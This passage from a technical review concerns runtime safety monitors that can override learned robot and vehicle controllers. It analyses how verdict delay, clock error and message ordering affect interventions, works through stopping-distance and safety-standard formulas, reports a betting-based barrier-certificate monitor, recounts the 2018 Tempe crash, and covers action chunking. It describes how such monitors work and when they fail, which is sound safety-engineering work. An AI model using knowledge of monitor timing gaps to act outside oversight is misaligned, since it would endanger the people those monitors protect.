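5. At each tick, the switch lets the learned controller's command through only if the remembered "safe" has a higher number than the remembered "unsafe", if it refers to the plan now in force, and if its age plus the possible clock error is within the expiry time.

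Under the first condition in step 5, only a newer verdict can clear an objection. When the late "safe" on measurement 14 arrives at tick 25, the switch already holds an "unsafe" on measurement 15, so the brakes stay on. The switch keeps only the highest number for each kind of verdict, so neither arrival order nor duplicates affect the result. In the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues note more generally that simultaneous updates can run in different orders without harm if the rule for merging them gives the same result either way.

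A lost verdict has little effect if the next one arrives. If all verdicts stop, the last "safe" verdict expires, and the learned controller can no longer command the machine until the switch receives a new "safe" verdict. Designers must decide separately what the machine does in the meantime.

The expiry time has to be longer than the normal delay, or the switch would reject every verdict. If verdicts arrive every 20 ms and are 120 ms old on arrival, an expiry time of 200 ms lets the system tolerate four lost verdicts in a row. A monitor that takes one measurement at a time needs an expiry time of at least 220 ms, because its newest verdict reaches that age at the last tick before the next one arrives.

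A long expiry time also causes a problem, because a "safe" verdict can become false before it expires. The vehicle travels 3 m in 200 ms, so the verdict stays true until it expires only if the vehicle had at least 3 m to spare at the measurement, assuming constant speed and a stationary obstacle. The monitor would have to require 21.75 m of free road instead of 18.75 m, or predict where the vehicle will be when the verdict arrives. Otherwise, the procedure still lets the commands of ticks 15 to 20 through, even though it matches every verdict correctly.

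### Verdicts under unknown delay

Some safety rules depend on several events and their order, for example that a barrier must open before a vehicle drives through. The newest measurement is not enough to check such a rule, and a lost or misplaced message can change the answer. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) points out that even without failures, network delays can cause messages to reach a monitor in any order. It describes buffering and sorting the messages as a naive solution.

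Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues used the battery system of a firefighting drone to measure the effects of sorting messages by publication time. One program published the battery level, and another published a status, such as "warning", with the identifier of the level message it referred to. The monitor checked that the two matched. Without sorting, the status often arrived before the level, and the monitor wrongly reported violations in every run. With sorting, every verdict was correct, but all messages had to wait for the quietest channel, which was used to change the warning lights. After the start, that channel carried nothing until the battery had dropped to 40%. By then the battery program had sent about 60 messages at 25 a second, so the oldest waiting message must have been delayed by roughly two seconds.

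A monitor can also work with an incomplete record. In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) developed a method with a third verdict for cases that late or lost messages leave open. Their prototype processed hundreds of events a second, which would be enough for a few sensors each reporting 50 times a second.

Sorting by timestamp works only if the timestamps are right. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) treats each timestamp as a range. If a clock can be wrong by up to *ε*, an event with timestamp *t* happened between *t* − *ε* and *t* + *ε*. Two events on different computers may have happened in either order if their timestamps differ by 2*ε* or less. The monitor checks the rule against every order that fits the messages, and commits to a verdict only if the result is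 the same for all of them.

The monitor also has to determine the time up to which its record is complete. Each computer numbers its messages so that the monitor can process them in the order they were sent. A computer with nothing to report sends an empty message from time to time. The monitor takes the last timestamp it has from each computer, finds the earliest, and subtracts *ε*. It has received the messages about every event before the resulting time.

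In the barrier example, the monitor is on the vehicle, the clock error is up to 5 ms, and the radio link takes 100 ms. The barrier sends a message every 25 ms. It opens at 1,000 ms by its own clock, and the vehicle drives through at 1,012 ms by the vehicle's clock.

| Vehicle's clock | What the monitor learns | Record complete up to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,012 ms | The vehicle drove through, between 1,007 and 1,017 ms; the barrier's last message has the timestamp 900 | 895 ms | Not yet decidable |
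| 1,100 ms | The barrier opened, between 995 and 1,005 ms | 995 ms | Not yet decidable |
| 1,125 ms | An empty message from the barrier with the timestamp 1,025 | 1,020 ms | The vehicle kept the rule |

At 1,100 ms the monitor has received messages about both events, but it gives no verdict on anything later than 995 ms, because other messages from that period may still be on their way. The verdict comes 113 ms after the vehicle drives through.

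Now suppose the vehicle's clock read 1,008 ms when it drove through, so the true time was between 1,003 and 1,013 ms. This range overlaps with the barrier's, so either event may have come first. Once the record is complete, the monitor returns "inconclusive", and no later message can change that. Waiting can resolve "not yet decidable", so a switch that receives both verdicts should handle them differently.

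The method of Henry and colleagues needs a reliable limit on clock error and needs every message to arrive eventually, but not within any fixed time. It can therefore guarantee that a verdict is correct, but not that it arrives in time to be useful.

*Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) considers a monitor that can observe when a signal arrives but not when it was sent. The paper treats the delay as the sum of an unknown constant and a jitter with a known limit. In its example, signal *a* must occur within the first 10 ms and signal *b* must not occur within the first 20 ms. The monitor receives *a* at 17.3 ms and *b* at 27.1 ms. If both signals obeyed the rule, *a* was delayed by at least 7.3 ms and *b* by at most 7.1 ms, a difference of at least 0.2 ms. If the jitter is smaller than that, the system broke the rule whatever the constant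 delay was. If the jitter can reach 0.3 ms, some possible timings satisfy the rule and others break it, so the monitor's verdict is inconclusive.

This monitor considers all the possible times of the signals, but it assumes that they arrive in the order in which they occurred. Fränzle and colleagues expect that allowing one signal to overtake another would slow their implementation severely. They tested it on a simulated gear controller with six rules. Over 10,000 observations, the monitor never took more than 1.2 ms to process one. But the time grew with the length of the record, from at most 0.18 ms in a run of 1,000 observations to about 1.1 ms in a run of 10,000, because the monitor had to track more possibilities. If the growth continued at that rate, which their runs were too short to establish, processing one observation would take a full 20 ms control period after roughly 200,000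 observations, or a little over an hour at 50 a second.

### Consistency, availability and latency

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer presented what became known as the CAP theorem. It says that when the network connecting a system's computers splits into parts that cannot communicate, the system must give up either consistency, which means that its parts agree on shared data, or availability, which means that it responds to requests. In 2021, Lee and colleagues replaced the split with a measurable latency, which becomes infinite when the connection breaks. They called the result the CAL theorem.

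Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems*, apply the theorem to machines with sensors and actuators. For one program that sends data to another, and that can process its own inputs at once, it reduces to

*W* = max(0, *X* + *N* + *E* − *S*).

*W* is the longest time the receiving program must wait before it can respond to an input of its own. *X* is the sender's execution time, *N* the network latency and *E* the error between the two clocks. *S* is the staleness the engineer tolerates, or how far the receiver's data may lag. Lee and colleagues call *W* unavailability and *S* inconsistency.

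In the example vehicle, the data are verdicts, *X* + *N* + *E* corresponds to the round-trip delay, and *S* corresponds to the expiry time.

| Tolerated staleness | Wait at a delay of 120 ms | Wait at a delay of 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 120 ms | 300 ms |
| 120 ms | None | 180 ms |
| 200 ms | None | 100 ms |
| 300 ms | None | None |

The first row is the blocking monitor, and the last is an asynchronous monitor that never has to wait. An engineer can choose a point between them, but each millisecond cut from the wait adds a millisecond to the age of the verdicts the switch accepts.

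Which of the two to give up depends on what a late response would do. Lee and colleagues describe a car in which a camera program and the driver's pedal operate the same brakes. The brakes must respond to the pedal at once, even if the camera program is late. They allow the camera's data to be up to 10 ms old and require a response within 3 ms, so the camera program's execution time, the network latency, the clock error and the time needed to process the pedal signal must total less than 13 ms. They conclude that this almost certainly rules out analysing the images in the cloud. Their other example is an intersection where driverless vehicles ask a roadside computer for permission to cross. If messages are late, the vehicles should wait outside, because entering without agreement could cause a collision.

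A safety switch should act on an "unsafe" verdict as soon as it arrives, even if verdicts on earlier measurements are still missing. It can wait for a newer verdict before permitting operation to resume.

Lee and colleagues build these choices into Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs on different computers. Each message carries a timestamp, and each program processes its inputs in timestamp order. As long as delays stay within the assumed limits, the same timestamped inputs always produce the same behaviour. An engineer can therefore replay a recorded drive and see the same interventions, which is hard when the result depends on which message arrived first.

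Before a program processes a message, it has to wait until it is sure that no message with an earlier timestamp is still on its way. Under what Lee and colleagues call centralised coordination, it waits for as long as that takes. If the network fails, the programs stay consistent but stop responding. Under decentralised coordination, the engineer sets a waiting time, after which the program assumes that no earlier message is coming. The program keeps responding and, if an earlier message does arrive, runs code that the engineer has written for that case.

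That safeguard fails if the network goes down completely. Lee and colleagues note that no messages then arrive, so none can arrive out of order, and the program keeps using outdated information without ever running the fault code. An expiry time solves this problem because the switch can measure the age of its last verdict on its own clock and detect that verdicts have stopped without receiving another message.

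## How delay moves the moment of intervention

A switch can match every verdict to the right measurement and still brake too late, because the vehicle keeps moving until the brakes act. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts late intervention among the main safety problems of robots that run on vision-language-action models. When only milliseconds remain, the time a safeguard takes to compute can make a correct decision useless.

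### The distance that a delay costs

Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *a* its braking deceleration and *τ* the total delay, from the moment the danger arises to the moment the brakes act. During the delay the vehicle covers *v* × *τ*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the vehicle needs

distance to stop = *v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2*a*).

Braking from 15 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m. A 120 ms delay before braking adds 1.8 m, for a total of 20.55 m, and a 300 ms delay adds 4.5 m, for a total of 23.25 m.

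Suppose the designer leaves out the delay and has the monitor object when the obstacle is 18.75 m away. After 120 ms, only 16.95 m remain. Braking over a distance *x* lowers the square of the speed by 2*ax*, so the vehicle reaches the obstacle with a squared speed of 225 − 2 × 6 × 16.95 = 21.6, or about 4.6 m/s. For this kind of threshold the calculation simplifies to

impact speed = √(2 × *a* × *v* × *τ*),

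provided that the brakes act before the vehicle reaches the obstacle.

| Total delay | Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 18.45 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 120 ms | 16.95 m | 4.6 m/s |
| 240 ms | 15.15 m | 6.6 m/s |
| 300 ms | 14.25 m | 7.3 m/s |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so even a short delay raises it considerably. The first 20 ms add 1.9 m/s, while the 60 ms between the last two rows add less than 1 m/s. Better brakes don't help if the designer uses them to move the threshold closer. With braking at 9 m/s², the threshold would be at 12.5 m, and a 120 ms delay would lead to an impact at 5.7 m/s instead of 4.6 m/s.

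The 240 ms row is the worst case for a monitor that takes one measurement at a time and needs 120 ms for each.

The formula also assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. With an asynchronous monitor, the learned controller is still in command then and may accelerate. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for 300 ms, the vehicle is travelling at 15.9 m/s when the brakes act, and it needs 25.7 m to stop instead of 23.25 m.

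### How safety standards charge for delay

Factory engineers convert delay into distance as a matter of routine. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, and the machine stops when a hand breaks a beam. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before the hand arrives. The current international standard for placing such devices is ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives its formula:

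*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*.

*S* is the required distance. *K* is the approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the overall response time, which ISO defines as the time from the actuation of the sensor until the risk has fallen as intended, usually because the machine has stopped. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far a hand can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, for example between two beams. *Z* is an allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. At walking speed, a monitor that adds 300 ms to *T* means the curtain must be 48 cm further from the machine.

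According to Pilz, an engineer can calculate *T* from its components or take the highest of ten measurements. Ten measurements are reasonable for a mechanical brake that takes about the same time at every stop, but they are a weak basis for a monitor with rare slow verdicts, like the delivery robot's. If the measurements are independent, an eleventh has a one in eleven chance of exceeding the highest of the first ten, possibly by a lot.

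If the machine itself can move towards the person, the 2024 edition adds a distance for its travel:

*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*₀ × *T* − (*d*/2) × *t*<sub>m</sub>² + (*a*/2) × *t*<sub>r</sub>².

Here *v*₀ is the machine's initial speed, *d* its deceleration and *t*<sub>m</sub> the time it spends braking. The last term allows for acceleration *a* during the response time *t*<sub>r</sub> of the safety controls. A mobile robot that travels at a steady 1 m/s, responds after 100 ms and brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 0.6 seconds and covers 0.35 m, the same result as *v* × *τ* + *v*²/(2*a*). A person walking towards it covers 0.96 m in that time. A further 300 ms of delay would add 0.78 m to the required distance, because both keep moving.

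Robots that work near people can apply this arithmetic continuously, slowing down or changing course as a person approaches. This is called speed and separation monitoring, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists it among the forms of collaboration in ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*, 2025). An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), required the distance between person and robot to cover how far each moves while the robot reacts and stops, plus allowances for intrusion and measurement error. A longer reaction time therefore increases the required distance because both the person and the robot can keep moving during it.

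For cars, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The minimum distance behind another car is

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *αρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car at *v*<sub>f</sub>. During its response time *ρ*, the rear car may accelerate at up to *α*. It then brakes at no less than *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. With a stationary obstacle, a response time of 300 ms and an acceleration of 3 m/s², this gives the 25.7 m calculated above. The assumption suits an asynchronous monitor, since nobody has proved that the learned controller will not accelerate before the verdict arrives.

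Carmakers also express the limit on delay as a time. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and react within that interval. Suppose a steering fault pushes the example vehicle sideways at 1.5 m/s, and the edge of the lane is 0.6 m away. The interval is 400 ms, so a monitor that takes 300 ms leaves 100 ms for the correction. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies when a network runs as built but misreads a scene.

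In all these calculations, the engineer enters the delay as a known number. That works for a light curtain because one broken beam is enough reason to stop. A monitor for a neural network seldom receives such a clear signal.

### Computing delay and evidence delay

Computing delay is the time a monitor needs to turn one measurement into a verdict and deliver it. Evidence delay is the time that passes before the measurements provide enough evidence for the monitor to flag a problem. For example, VLA-Corrector has evidence delay because its rule waits for five abnormal scores.

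If the example vehicle brakes only after five consecutive "unsafe" verdicts, and verdicts arrive every 20 ms, the rule adds 80 ms. The total delay becomes 200 ms, and with the uncorrected threshold of 18.75 m the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. If the monitor processes one measurement at a time, verdicts arrive 120 ms apart. Each of the four additional verdicts then adds the monitor's full computing time, so the rule adds 480 ms and the impact speed rises to 10.4 m/s.

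Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built a monitor whose delay is almost all evidence delay. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns every state a non-negative number, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If *B* does not rise on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most *B*'s starting value. Cao and colleagues use data from normal operation to train a neural network as *B*, so the certificate can become invalid when an actuator wears out or something pushes the robot.

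The monitor tests the certificate by betting against it. It starts with a stake *M* = 1 and updates it at each step:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λ* × *δ*).

Here *δ* is the change in *B*, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it observes the change. It bets more when *B* has recently been rising and nothing when *B* has been falling. As long as the certificate is valid, these bets cannot increase *M* on average, so the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.1, the monitor raises the alarm when *M* reaches 10, and false alarms occur in at most one run in ten.

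Allowing fewer false alarms lengthens the evidence delay. Suppose a fault causes *M* to grow by 5% at each step, starting from 1. If the designer tolerates false alarms in one run in ten, *M* has to reach 10, which takes 48 steps, or 2.4 seconds at 20 steps a second. Tolerating them in only one run in a hundred raises the threshold to 100, which takes 95 steps to reach, about twice as long.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They injected six faults. Some rotated the movement commands by 90° to 180°, and others pushed the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised the alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. Of 180 runs with faults, the arm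 left the workspace in 83 without the stop and in 19 with it.

Evaluating *B* took 0.42 ms per step, less than 1% of the 50 ms control period, but the alarms took far longer. In one run with the bottle, a fault reversed the direction of the commands, and the alarm came at step 154, 7.7 seconds into the run. That was early enough, because without the stop the arm left the workspace at step 206. Among all exits that an alarm preceded, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. But some faults drove the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, and a faster processor could not have prevented these exits because the monitor had not yet gathered enough evidence.

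The computing time would also be longer on a real robot. In the simulation, *B* received 134 exact coordinates, including the positions of all the objects, but a real robot would have to estimate many of these from camera images. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the arm will leave the workspace. The arm can approach the edge without triggering an alarm if *B* behaves as the certificate allows.

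### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a deliberate delay in the car's software.

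Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over. Uber said it added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the hazard was still there after the second, and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

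| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, and the system assumes that it will stay where it is |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.8 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
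| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle in the car's path; the suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The speeds and times imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m, so immediate full braking at that rate would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. One second later, less than 4 m remained, and the same braking would have reduced it only to about 37 mph. The car could physically brake harder than this. The Tempe police put its average braking on that road at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², enough to stop in about 21 m. But removing the one-second wait would not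 have been enough by itself, because the jerk limit would have spread the build-up to 7 m/s² over 1.4 seconds.

The system had also lost time before the suppression began. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the emergency only 4.4 seconds later. Each time her classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement and treated her as a new object, so evidence did not accumulate as it does in the stake *M*. The system was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away, and braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped the car before it reached her.

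The operator was supposed to cover the one-second wait, but the system did not alert her when it began. She had been looking down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it was whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

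The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. The suppression was a rule in the driving software, not a late verdict from a separate monitor. The crash therefore doesn't prove that waiting for confirmation is always wrong, but it shows how dangerous waiting becomes when it begins after the last chance to stop within the braking limit and nothing else is ready to act. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake up to the limit even if that can only reduce the force of an impact.

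### Late and needless interventions

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes for no visible reason can cause a crash behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB figures do not show how many of the 25 followed a needless stop.

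Allowing for delay causes needless interventions even if the monitor never misreads a measurement. Suppose the example vehicle's learned controller has detected the obstacle and is braking at 5 m/s² to stop 1 m short of it, so no intervention is necessary. The table compares three settings of the monitor, first if the learned controller misses the obstacle and then during this normal stop.

| Delay that the monitor allows for | Obstacle missed, actual delay 120 ms | Obstacle missed, actual delay 300 ms | Normal stop |
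|---|---|---|---|
| None | Impact at 4.6 m/s | Impact at 7.3 m/s | No intervention |
| 120 ms | Stops at the obstacle | Impact at 5.7 m/s | No intervention |
| 300 ms | Stops 2.7 m short | Stops at the obstacle | Objects at about 19.4 m |

Only the last setting prevents every collision, but it is also the only one that interrupts the normal stop. This happens because the monitor's calculation uses a constant speed for the next 300 ms, although the vehicle is already braking. Shields that allow for delay also brake earlier than those that don't.

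Misread measurements cause the other needless interventions. At 50 verdicts a second, a monitor delivers 180,000 an hour. If one in 100,000 is wrongly "unsafe", the vehicle brakes needlessly almost twice an hour. Requiring two "unsafe" verdicts in a row would add 20 ms of delay and practically eliminate these stops if the errors were independent. They are not, because a reflection that causes one error usually lasts for several images. If each wrong verdict has a 50% chance of being followed by another, requiring five in a row adds 80 ms of delay and still leaves about one needless stop every nine hours. If the learned controller overlooks a real obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the vehicle then makes more than a thousand needless stops for every useful one.

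Cao and colleagues measured the trade on their robot arm by changing how much evidence the alarm required over the course of a run.

| Value of *M* that triggers the alarm | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Alarms in 180 faulty runs | Runs that left the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 at the start, rising to 10 | 27% of runs | 137 | 19 |
| 10 throughout | 10% of runs | 131 | 40 |
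| 546 at the start, falling to 10 | 10% of runs | 63 | 65 |

The main experiment used the most impatient setting, which produced no alarm in 30 fault-free runs. By the 3/*n* rule, this only shows that the false-alarm rate is probably below 10%. A separate simulation of a system with a valid certificate shows more clearly that the impatient setting causes more false alarms. From the worst starting state, the impatient setting raised false alarms in 3.5% of runs, the constant threshold in 0.9% and the patient setting in 0.1%.

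Some of the stops were also not needed to keep the arm inside the workspace. The monitor raised 137 alarms, but only 83 runs would have left the workspace without the stop, so at least 54 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside. With the weaker of the two pushing forces, no run left the workspace even without the stop, yet the monitor stopped 15 of 30. The faults were real, so the alarms were correct about the certificate. The stops also had little effect on task completion, since the arm completed its task in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it. The same stops would prevent more tasks from being completed on a robot that can usually finish its work despite a small fault.

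Varying the threshold during the run cannot remove the conflict. Cao and colleagues prove that if the threshold falls below 1/*α* at any step, some system with a valid certificate will trigger false alarms with probability above *α*. Their thresholds also depend on how long the run has lasted, not on how close the arm is to the edge.

For a vehicle, distance is the more useful guide, because it determines how long confirmation can safely take. If the obstacle is at distance *d* and the vehicle holds its speed, the available time is

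time to confirm = (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v* − *τ*,

where *τ* now covers only the delay without confirmation. With a worst-case delay of 300 ms, the example vehicle has 1.1 seconds to confirm an obstacle at 40 m and about 0.12 seconds at 25 m. A monitor can therefore require strong evidence at long range and accept weaker evidence as the distance shrinks. In Tempe, the rule worked the other way round. A one-second check that began 2.6 seconds before impact would have just left room to stop at 7 m/s², if the brakes had acted immediately. The system began its check when that room was already gone.

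Once no time is left to confirm a hazard, the decision to brake depends on how much harm each error would do. If *N* is the harm from a needless stop and *L* the harm from a late one, braking is better when the probability of a real hazard exceeds *N* / (*N* + *L*). If a late stop is 99 times as harmful, the vehicle should brake once the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%, and most of its stops at that threshold may be needless.

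## How delay makes control jerky

A needless stop is harmful partly because it is sudden, which can throw passengers forward or make a robot arm drop its load. Delay can make motion jerky even when every verdict is correct. A machine may pause while a computation finishes, jump when a new plan replaces the old one, or jolt when the backup controller takes over. Late verdicts can also make it switch back and forth between controllers, and a late intervention must be more forceful.

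### Pauses while a computation finishes

A robot that runs synchronously executes an action chunk, stops while the network computes the next one, and then moves again. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes this as the default in many earlier systems. In the paper's experiments, the synchronous robot executed 25 actions of 20 ms each, then waited about 90 ms for the next chunk. With 200 ms of added delay, the pause grew to about 290 ms, more than a third of each cycle.

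Each pause forces the robot to brake and accelerate again. A robot hand moving at 0.2 m/s that stops within one 20 ms period decelerates at 10 m/s², more than the example vehicle does under full braking. A real arm takes somewhat longer to stop, but its motion still differs from the demonstrations the network learned from. Black and colleagues point out that the pauses therefore put the network in situations it wasn't trained for.

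A machine can pause only if it can hold still. An arm under position control can do this, but a robot balancing on one leg would fall over.

The example vehicle keeps moving while it waits for a blocking monitor, but its commands change in larger steps. Suppose its deceleration should increase at a steady 3 m/s³. Each step is 0.06 m/s² with a new command every 20 ms, but 0.36 m/s² with one every 120 ms. If the brakes apply the larger step within 20 ms, the jerk is 18 m/s³, six times the intended value.

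### Jumps between action chunks

To avoid pauses, the network can start computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. If the computation takes *d* control periods, the robot executes *d* more actions from the current chunk. It then skips the first *d* actions of the new chunk, whose time has passed, and continues from action *d* + 1.

The two chunks may not meet at that point. The network computed the new one from an observation that is *d* periods old. There is also often more than one good way to do a task, and a network that generates its chunks from random noise may produce a different one each time. Black and colleagues illustrate this with an arm whose old plan passes above an obstacle and whose new plan passes below it. If the plans are 4 cm apart when the robot changes over, the arm would have to move at 2 m/s to cross the gap within 20 ms, even though each plan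 is smooth.

One simple remedy is temporal ensembling, which averages all the actions that overlapping chunks propose for the same moment and executes the result. But the average of a path above an obstacle and a path below it may lead straight into the obstacle. In simulations by Black and colleagues, averaging performed poorly even without delay.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence developed real-time chunking, which freezes the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready. The network generates the remaining actions to fit the frozen ones, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph to fit the rest.

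The method works with networks that start from random numbers for all the actions in a chunk and refine them in several steps. During refinement, the method pulls the new chunk towards the old one, with a different weight for each action. The table shows the weights for a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of four periods, and an old chunk that ends five actions before the new one.

| Action in the new chunk | Weight of the old plan | Reason |
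|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | The robot executes the old actions while the network computes |
| 5 to 11 | Falls from 0.71 to 0.01 | The old plan covers these actions, but the robot can still change them |
| 12 to 16 | 0 | The old plan has ended |

The weights in the middle row follow

*W* = *c* × (e<sup>*c*</sup> − 1) / (e − 1),

where *c* falls in equal steps, here from 7/8 to 1/8. At each refinement step, the network computes a direction *v* in which to change the unfinished chunk *A*. The method estimates the finished chunk *Â*, compares it with the old plan *Y*, and corrects the direction to

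*v* + min(*β*, *k*) × (*Y* − *Â*) × *W* × ∂*Â*/∂*A*.

The derivative shows how a change to the unfinished chunk would affect the finished one. The factor *k* sets the strength of the pull, and *β* caps it because it would otherwise be infinite at the first step. Black and colleagues found that without the cap, the method became unstable with the small number of refinement steps that robots use.

The pull makes the new chunk resemble the old one without guaranteeing an exact match, even in the frozen part. This is why the method also gives weight to actions 5 to 11. When Black and colleagues based the pull on the frozen actions alone and the delay was short, it was so weak that the new chunk could still change strategy.

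The method needs an estimate of the delay before the computation starts, so it uses the longest delay recently measured. If the computation takes longer than that, the robot executes old actions that the method did not freeze, and the chunks may no longer join smoothly. The chunk must also last at least twice as long as the delay. A chunk of 50 actions of 20 ms each lasts 1 second, so the delay can be at most 500 ms.

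Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of zero to four periods and 2,048 runs per data point. It tolerated delay better than switching to each new chunk, averaging, or computing 64 candidate chunks and selecting one that fits the old plan. Its lead over the candidate-selection method grew with the delay.

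They then tested it on two-armed robots controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the same company. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding crumpled laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The team ran each combination of task, method and delay ten times, totalling 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. The initial delay was about six periods, and adding 100 or 200 ms raised it to about 11 or 16.

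The main measure was throughput, the completed share of a task divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant with 100 and 200 ms of added delay. Its throughput did not fall as the delay grew, while the throughput of synchronous execution fell linearly. With 100 or 200 ms of added delay, both versions of averaging made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

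Real-time chunking was still faster than synchronous execution after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes with it. Real-time chunking also did much better at lighting the candle, the only task in which the robot could not try again after a mistake.

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results in *FutureRTC*. They ran π0.5 on simulated tasks in which it succeeded 96.6% of the time without delay.

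| Method | Success at 5 periods of delay | 10 periods | 15 periods | 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Network receives the actual future image and robot state | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

In these tests, real-time chunking was only slightly better than simple switching until the delay became long. Most of Black and colleagues' tasks gave the robot several minutes to retry, which may have hidden mistakes that would have made a run fail here. Jiang and colleagues also measured spikes in acceleration where the chunks met.

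The last row of the table is possible only in a simulator, which can supply the future image. It shows that outdated input caused the loss, not computing and moving at the same time. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects part of that input. It adds the actions that the robot will execute during the computation to the robot's present position, and gives the network the resulting future position with the old image. The network needed further training, because current models make little use of the robot's position.

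FutureRTC also predicts how the camera image will change as the robot moves, which adds less than 4 ms to the computation. But Jiang and colleagues note that it may work less well when other things move independently. If a person reaches into the robot's path during the computation, the robot's planned actions contain no information about that movement.

### Smooth motion and fast reaction

A robot that moves without pauses or jumps may still react late. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, define reaction time as the interval between a sudden event and the robot's response. Let *L* be the time for one call to the network, and *E* the time that the robot takes to execute the actions it uses from each chunk. If the event can happen at any moment, the average reaction time is

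synchronous: 1.5 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*,

asynchronous: *L* + 0.5 × *E*.

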